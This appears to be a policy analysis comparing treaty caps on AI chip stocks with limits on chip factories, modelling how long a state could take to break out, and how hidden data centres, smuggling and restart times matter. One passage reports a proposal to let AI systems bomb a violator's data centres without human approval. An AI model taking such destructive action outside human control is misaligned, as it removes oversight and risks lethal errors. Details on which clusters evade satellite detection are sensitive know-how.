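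Moving the factories would be harder than moving the data centres. TSMC's second Arizona fab is taking about twice as long to build as its first 5-nanometre fab in Tainan did, and a site in Mongolia would have fewer suppliers and experienced engineers nearby than Arizona. Until the scenario's robots had built new plants, most advanced chips would still come from Taiwan and South Korea. Both countries would have to accept that a foreign power could destroy their most valuable industry over a dispute between two other states.

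Third countries would also complicate the threat of destruction. Davidson points out that once Europe had caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy them if necessary. Factories in any third country would raise the same problem.

Carrying out the threat would also become far more damaging, because if AI and robots ran much of the economy, destroying fabs, robots and data centres would destroy most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia had already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger resistance to destroying factories. As one remedy, he suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could also trigger the bombing.

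### How the planners answer

One of Plan A's authors accepts much of the objection, agreeing that extra computing power could make a collapse more dangerous than having no slowdown at all. The author therefore considers it essential to prepare to destroy that computing power. Putting data centres in Mongolia and Canada is part of the answer. If they were far from the rival's territory, their owner might try to defend them and start a war, or both sides might decide that destroying them was not worth it. Close to the rival, they would be so hard to defend that the owner would do better to destroy them and leave. The author's reply does not mention fabs.

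The author argues more broadly that a slowdown should produce as much safety research as possible, not just last as long as possible. The author estimates that a ten-year slowdown has a 95 percent chance of leading to a very good future if it follows Plan A well, and a 50 percent chance if governments simply enforce harsh compute caps that leave no room for safety research. Without a slowdown, the estimate is 20 percent. These are one person's guesses, and they leave out the chance that the agreement fails early.

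Growth also helps the planners by making secret projects less dangerous. They estimate that inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent, those chips would equal only about 0.015 percent of the legal stock once it had grown a hundredfold. The author puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20 percent, but considers the deal's collapse the bigger danger.

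Forethought proposes a halt to adding computing power and building chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. Software would leak to secret projects more easily than chips, and the resulting models might be harder to understand. But governments could start with this plan and add chips later if needed. If they started with Plan A and found they could not detect violations quickly, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that had become extremely valuable. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer and prefers to keep the choice open.

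The planners have since listed a version of Plan A that limits mainly computing power as worth working out in detail, and they concede that it might be easier to enforce. One of them thinks it could compete with their own plan.

The objection applies to monitored production too. If a treaty tracked every new accelerator without limiting the number, the stock would also keep growing, and members would have no agreement to destroy it when the treaty ended.

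### Taking the supply chain apart

A simpler response to the danger of accumulated compute is to remove both the chips and the factories. Supporters argue that this is feasible because few companies make advanced chips and EUV machines, and almost all of them are in the United States or allied countries. Governments could buy out these companies, pay owners generously for their accelerators, and monitor the industry's former engineers to stop anyone from restarting production in secret. Supporters consider this monitoring much less intrusive than watching everyone's use of AI. Some would also destroy the machines that make EUV equipment.

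This approach would leave the least chip-making capacity in place if the agreement failed. Producing the first new accelerators might take 20 to 32 months, or longer if ASML had also closed.

Buying back the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would cost about $500 billion before any premium, based on Nvidia's average price of $25,000 for its Hopper accelerators. The chip companies would also need compensation.

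Supporters argue that people would give up little except AI, since phones and laptops have improved only slowly in recent years. That is probably true of going back to older designs, but enough factories would have to remain to make them. TSMC's processes of 5 nanometres and below brought in 69 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and many of those wafers became phone and PC processors. Moving those products to older lines would take redesigns and new capacity. HBM and ordinary memory share most of their production lines, so removing all the plants that can make HBM would also remove a large part of the world's DRAM production. A narrower plan could remove only HBM stacking and CoWoS packaging lines, which would spare consumers but delay a breakout by months instead of years.

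Enforcement would depend on what counted as an advanced factory. SMIC makes 7-nanometre accelerators without EUV machines, so a treaty that destroyed only EUV lines would leave China with the most capable factories in the world. Removing DUV lines too would affect the supply of chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines. Any mature-node plants that stayed open could still make weaker accelerators.

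The planners' main doubt is that dismantling would miss some chips. One member of the AI Futures Project thinks the idea may be as good as Plan A or better, but points out that a secret project with 100,000 accelerators, which would be minor in a world full of legal data centres, might be the most powerful AI developer in a world without them. If negotiations over restarting AI research took a decade, the secret project could improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold and come close to automating AI research.

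Supporters concede that dismantling becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because more accelerators will be in circulation and more people will know how to make them. Models that anyone can download are also becoming more capable, so a state might need fewer hidden chips to do something dangerous.

### Which controls fail first

The amount of computing needed for a dangerous AI system will probably fall as algorithms improve, so a treaty would have to control smaller and smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that this would undermine the search for hidden chips before either of their other two enforcement tasks.

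A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts. Its building would be small for that load but have large cooling towers usually found only on much bigger buildings, so satellite images can reveal it. Smaller data centres look like ordinary buildings. The last column uses the half-speed assumption from earlier.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
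|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

A satellite-image classifier cited in the study found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Electricity records do little to identify small data centres, because 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts and millions of other businesses use similar amounts. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

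The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger than the 2025 agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. *If Anyone Builds It* anticipates that satellites will miss small sites, and its treaty relies on sales records, interviews with technicians and domestic police to find them. A cluster that evaded these checks could exceed the treaty's training limit in days or weeks. Exceeding the limit would not make a model superintelligent, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times that many operations to train.

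Controls on new production remain more effective as a treaty's compute limit falls. Inspectors can follow an accelerator from the factory whether the limit is ten thousand chips or ten. Secret factories become harder to stop, because a violator could use fewer or weaker chips, which a smaller, less advanced fab might be able to make. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips so that production controls last longer.

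This part of the study is based on reasoning about size and gives no estimate of how small a useful secret fab could be. The reasoning is convincing for logic and memory plants, which need large clean rooms and a lot of power, but less so for packaging lines, which would fit in a converted factory. Huawei's purchases through a network of related companies suggest that buying equipment in secret is easier than hiding a fab.

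If governments controlled new production from the start, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Any chips they missed would wear out within a few years, and the owners could not secretly replace them. Under a treaty that counted only existing chips, governments would have to repeat the search indefinitely, while the smallest dangerous cluster became steadily harder to find.

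The study considers only whether controls are technically feasible. It leaves out consumer graphics chips, political resistance and the response to a violation. It also assumes that a violator hides its work, but a government could expel the inspectors instead. Tracking would then end on the same day at every factory on its territory, and how soon new accelerators arrived would depend on what the treaty had allowed those factories to keep.

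## Whether limiting factories buys more warning than limiting stocks

A government that expelled inspectors would have computing power from the accelerators it already held and from any its factories could still make. A short model shows how much each source would contribute.

Suppose a forbidden project needs W chip-months of computing, where a chip-month is the work of one H100-equivalent running for a month. The state holds S chips. New chips start to arrive after L months, at a steady r a month. The project finishes at month T, where

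S·T + r(T − L)²/2 = W

The first term is the work done by the existing chips, and the second is the work done by new ones. By month T the factories have delivered r(T − L) new chips. These have run for (T − L)/2 months on average, because the earliest have run for T − L months and the latest have just arrived. If the existing chips can finish the project before month L, the factories contribute nothing and T is W/S.

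This example uses W = 600,000, L = 4 and r = 10,000. If the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed, as assumed earlier, 600,000 chip-months is about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, a little above the highest training limit in the proposed treaties. Four months is too short for a cold start, so the example assumes a state that already has some half-finished chips. With a stock of 50,000, the equation reduces to T² + 2T − 104 = 0, and T is 9.2 months. With a stock of 5,000, it becomes T² − 7T − 104 = 0, and T is 14.3 months.

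| Chips held | Months to finish, stock alone | Months to finish, with new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 50,000 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 20,000 | 30 | 12.4 |
| 5,000 | 120 | 14.3 |
| None | never | 15.0 |

Closing the factories adds no warning against a state with 200,000 chips, under three months against one with 50,000, and almost nine years against one with 5,000. The last column levels off at 15 months because the factories would need that long on their own. So if the factories remain, cutting a state's stock from 20,000 chips to none adds less than three months.

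As a rule of thumb, the size of the factories makes no difference when S is larger than W/L, because the project ends before they deliver any chips. A cap on stocks can give at most L + √(2W/r) months of warning, which is the time a state with no chips would need to finish the project.

### Restart times and factory output

Four months and 10,000 chips were chosen for convenience. The next table keeps the same project and output but replaces the lag with the restart times estimated earlier for different kinds of cap.

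| Condition of the supply chain | First new accelerators (L) | Finish with 50,000 chips | Finish with 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies and HBM in storage | 2 months | 8.2 months | 12.4 months |
| Fabs busy with consumer chips, packaging idle | 8 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Fabs busy, packaging dismantled | 11–14 | 11.9–12.0 | 21–24 |
| All lines mothballed | 11–17 | 11.9–12.0 | 21–27 |
| All lines stripped of tools | 20–32 | 12.0 | 30–41 |

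Each extra month of restart time delays the finish by a fraction of a month, equal to the share of the state's chips that are new at the finish. For the state that started with 5,000 chips and a four-month lag, 95 percent of its chips would be new by then, so an extra month of restart time delays the finish by almost a full month. For the state that started with 50,000, it delays the finish by about half a month, and by nothing once the lag passes a year. Stripping every fab in the world would delay the first state by a year or more and the second by less than a month, and would also lead to the loss of phones and computers.

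The assumed output of 10,000 H100s a month was also tiny, taking only about 240 logic wafers at 42 good dies per wafer. The table below raises the output and keeps L at eight months, which is also roughly how long SMIC needs to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend. The table assumes that logic, memory and packaging all keep pace.

| New chips per month | Where the figure comes from | Finish with 50,000 chips | Finish with 5,000 chips |
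|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Illustration | 11.1 months | 18.1 months |
| 44,000 | Huawei, late 2025 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| 73,000 | Huawei, forecast for 2026 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 150,000 | A packaging line of 5,000 wafers a month | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| 1.5 million | All designers, late 2025 | 8.5 | 8.9 |

If factories are as large as today's, the warning time depends almost entirely on how long they take to restart. Stocks below 50,000 chips make little difference, and neither would a further rise in output. A treaty that halved the size of an idle chip industry would therefore add much less warning than one that made the industry slower to restart, for example by removing its packaging lines.

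Growth in output matters less than its prominence in forecasts suggests, because these projects end before exponential growth has had much time to build up. If output starts at 10,000 chips a month after the four-month lag used earlier and grows 2.5-fold a year, the industry's recent pace, the state with 5,000 chips finishes in 13.1 months, compared with 14.3 if output stays constant. At the sixfold pace of 2023, it finishes in 12.3 months. Even at that pace, the state with 50,000 chips finishes less than half a month sooner than it would with constant output.

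### The world's stock today

Existing stocks are far above the levels at which factories would matter. Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million chips is best read as a measure of computing power, because it matches the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. The count covers sales, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler. Installation can take weeks or months more. The count leaves out unsold inventory and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

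Figures for the five main designers in Voronoi's *Ranked* add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, or 1.5 million a month, so the stock equalled about 13 months of output. This ratio stays stable as long as the growth rate does. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year through 2026, they would add some 33 million H100-equivalents, bringing the stock to about 53 million, or 14 months of output at the new, much higher rate. That would be a 2.6-fold rise, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports the same growth in computing capacity over the past year.

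Such stocks can also be compared with the needs of a larger project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, and that about half of its 2025 computing went to research and training. If the growth was steady, that half comes to roughly 5 million chip-months. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to build a system more capable than any that exists, so this figure is a crude stand-in.

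| Stock, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Time for 600,000 chip-months | Time for 5 million chip-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in operation | 16 million | 27 hours | 10 days |
| Google | 5 million | 4 days | 1 month |
| OpenAI, mostly rented | 1.74 million | 10 days | 3 months |
| Chinese companies | 1.16 million | 16 days | 4 months |
| One hidden site | 100,000 | 6 months | 4 years |
| A smaller hidden site | 10,000 | 5 years | 42 years |

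Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives the figure for Google and attributes over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power to five American companies. The times are for a government that seizes the chips and puts all of them to work on one project, which would be hard across many sites and several owners. Even if only a tenth of China's chips worked well together, they would finish the smaller project in five months, before a factory that restarted on the first day delivered a chip.

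With a restart time of eight months, W/L is 75,000 chips for the smaller project and 625,000 for the larger. A state with more chips than that would finish the project before its factories restarted, so they would not speed up its breakout. If ten states each kept 75,000 chips, the world would have 750,000, under 4 percent of the 2025 stock. Governments would therefore have to accept a cut of more than 96 percent, close to the 98 percent cut Iran made to its uranium stockpile. Until they had made most of that cut, a production ban would add almost nothing to the time a breakout takes.

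The result changes a little if the factories never stopped. If they keep delivering 1.5 million chips a month and each chip takes three months to install, the new chips would add about a quarter to the work done by the existing 20.2 million over the first year.

### When the warning starts

T measures how long a violator needs. If other states notice at month D, their warning time is only T − D.

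A fixed stock of chips does the same amount of computing in each of those months, but a state that relies on new chips does almost none at first and then speeds up, so half of its computing takes place in the last three or four months. The table uses the original numbers, with a four-month lag and 10,000 new chips a month.

| Others notice at | 50,000 chips: warning left | 50,000 chips: work done | 5,000 chips: warning left | 5,000 chips: work done |
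|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 9.2 months | 0% | 14.3 months | 0% |
| Month 4 | 5.2 | 33% | 10.3 | 3% |
| Month 7 | 2.2 | 66% | 7.3 | 13% |

If the other states need six months to respond, they have to notice within about three months with the larger stock and within eight with the smaller one.

A late response can still help if it stops the factories. Suppose other states shut the plants in month 7, when the state that began with 5,000 chips has received another 30,000. It then has 35,000 chips and 520,000 chip-months of work left, so it finishes almost 22 months after it started instead of 14. If they shut the plants before month 4, it would still need the 120 months its original chips required. Shutting factories achieves much less against a state with a large stock, because other states would also have to find and disable chips already running.

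Inspectors are also more likely to detect a breakout at a factory, where they would see a change of product on the first day, than at a data centre. A data centre that switches from permitted to forbidden work keeps the same building and uses much the same power, so without monitoring of the chips themselves, other states might not notice until the project was over. A limit on factories can thus lengthen the warning by delaying the finish and by revealing the breakout sooner. The delay exists only when stocks are small, and earlier detection depends on having inspectors in place when the breakout starts.

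### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing, which lowers W. With the original numbers, a fall in W from 600,000 to 60,000 would cut the time for the state with 5,000 chips from 14.3 months to 6.4. If W fell to 20,000, that state would finish in four months, just as the first new chip arrived. Below that level, closing factories would add no warning, even against a stock this small.

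The decline undermines both limits, but one argument for closing factories still holds. Suppose that W falls to a third each year, that a state holds 50,000 chips of evenly spread ages, and that chips last four years. The table shows how long the stock would take if the breakout began in a given year.

| Breakout begins | Worn-out chips replaced | No production |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 12 months | 12 months |
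| After 1 year | 4 | 5.3 |
| After 2 years | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| After 3 years | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| After 4 years | 0.1 | no chips left |

The warning time shrinks for three years under either policy. In the fourth, the production ban more than offsets algorithmic progress because the last chips wear out. The real change would be more gradual. Epoch AI notes that the lifetime of AI hardware is disputed, and a government planning a breakout could keep some chips switched off to preserve them. The threefold rate of algorithmic progress is also an assumption, and progress might be slower if the treaty left researchers with little computing power or restricted their work. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a ban on research could slow the decline in warning time.

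Progress in hardware and training methods has a similar effect. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the same computing power will fit into smaller sites over time, and that new methods of training over slow connections could spread the work across consumer graphics chips. Most of the proposed limits, whether on factories or on stocks, don't cover those chips.

### Power and buildings

An accelerator needs a building, cooling and electricity to run. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the state with 5,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, to run the 108,000 it would have at the end of its breakout.

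The model can include this as a ceiling on the number of chips that can run at once, with any chips made beyond it going unused. With the original numbers and no ceiling, the state finishes in 14.3 months. If it has power and space for 50,000 chips, it reaches the ceiling at month 8.5 and the project takes 17.6 months. If it has room for only 20,000, the project takes almost 34 months, longer than if all the lines had been mothballed when it began.

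At the whole industry's late-2025 output, new chips would add more than 1.5 gigawatts of power demand every month, since a Blackwell B300 is rated at 1,400 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the power consumption of all AI computing, tens of gigawatts, to that of New York state.

How much delay this adds depends on what happened to the old data centres. A state that destroyed or exported its accelerators to comply with a cap might still have the halls, transformers and cooling plant they used. It could fill them as soon as new chips arrived, and better chips would provide more computing in the same space. By the ratings in Epoch AI's sales database, a B200 uses about 480 watts per H100-equivalent, so the electricity supply that once ran H100s could support nearly one and a half times as much computing with B200s. A state without empty halls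 could take power from other industries, but it would still need somewhere to put the chips.

Builders have also been fast when money was plentiful. The computing power of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, rising from about 80,000 H100-equivalents that month to 300,000 by June 2025. Those builders had ready suppliers and large grid connections planned in advance, and there might be fewer of both after years under a cap.

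Power and buildings therefore limit a production breakout, and a treaty could reinforce that limit by removing grid connections or cooling plants without harming the supply of phones. Limits on power and buildings don't affect chips that are already running. They also add to the warning, since a 150-megawatt site is well above the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably find a data centre.

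### Do factories respond too slowly to matter?

Some critics think chip policy acts on the wrong timescale. A new fab takes three to five years to build. If dangerous AI is two years away, the chips that will determine the outcome are already installed or on order, and it makes no difference who is building factories now. If it is fifteen years away, countries that lack advanced fabs today will have had time to build them, and limits on today's fabs will have lapsed or failed. On this view, chip production matters only if dangerous AI arrives between those dates.

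The argument is strong against policies that add factories or restrict machine sales. If a government blocked an order for an EUV machine, output would not change for 14 to 30 months, the time between an order and the first accelerators made with the machine.

This argument is weaker against stopping factories that already run, which slows the growth of the stock from the first months. On the projection above, chips sold during 2026 make up about 60 percent of the stock at the end of that year. If governments had halted sales at the end of 2025, the world would have had 20 million H100-equivalents a year later instead of 53 million, and every project that depended on the existing stock would have taken more than two and a half times as long. The benefit comes before a breakout instead of during it, and it doesn't depend on whether anybody breaks the cap.

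The in-between period is also wider than the critics allow, because existing fabs that make phone chips could deliver accelerators after eight months and so affect any breakout longer than that. The critics' argument does show that a government cannot wait for signs of danger and then rely on closing factories. If existing chips were enough to complete a breakout in less than eight months, closing the fabs would come too late to help. Even small stocks could be enough if AI itself made research much faster.

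### Leaks from running factories

A cap on stocks alone leaves factories running at a scale that makes small leaks dangerous. Diverting 1% of late-2025 output would yield 15,000 H100-equivalents a month, 50% more than the secret production assumed in the model, with no delay to restart factories.

Leaks of that size have probably happened already. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 each, that would pay for about 120,000 H100s, though the true number is probably lower because servers cost more than the chips inside them and buyers of smuggled goods pay a premium. 120,000 H100s would be well under 1 percent of the computing power that the industry sold in those two years, but under the model's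 assumptions they could finish a project of 600,000 chip-months in five months.

Factories that keep running can also make a capped stock more useful without making it larger. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while computing power measured in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold. If a cap counted only H100-equivalents, owners could stay within the cap while replacing old chips with ones that run far more agents. For a project that used thousands of AI agents as researchers, S would in effect grow every year.

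Limits on factories close these gaps because inspectors at a few plants can count every chip that leaves. If stocks were so small that a few tens of thousands of chips would matter, it is hard to see how a cap on stocks could hold without limits on factories.

### Hidden stocks

Neither limit restricts chips that inspectors never found. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips they could not link to a named company. That would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which is their rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would finish the smaller project in about 18 days, though hiding that many in one place would be very difficult.

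Closing factories matters most when the hidden stock is too small to finish the project quickly. The project needs 600,000 chip-months of work. Suppose inspectors miss 10,000 chips. If factories take eight months to restart and then produce at Huawei's late-2025 rate, the state that owns the chips finishes in 12.6 months. With no production, it would need five years, and the chips would wear out first. If chips last four years and their ages are evenly spread, each has an average of 24 months of work left. The 10,000 chips could then do at most 240,000 chip-months, and a stock of fewer than 25,000 could never finish the project without replacements. A stock of 100,000 chips would finish in six or seven months, before restarted factories had delivered anything, so other states would see no sign of the project at the fabs.

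The safe level falls as the computing requirement falls. If W dropped to 200,000 after a year, about 8,000 hidden chips would be enough. Inspectors would therefore have to keep searching for a few years even with the factories closed, until most of the chips they missed had worn out.
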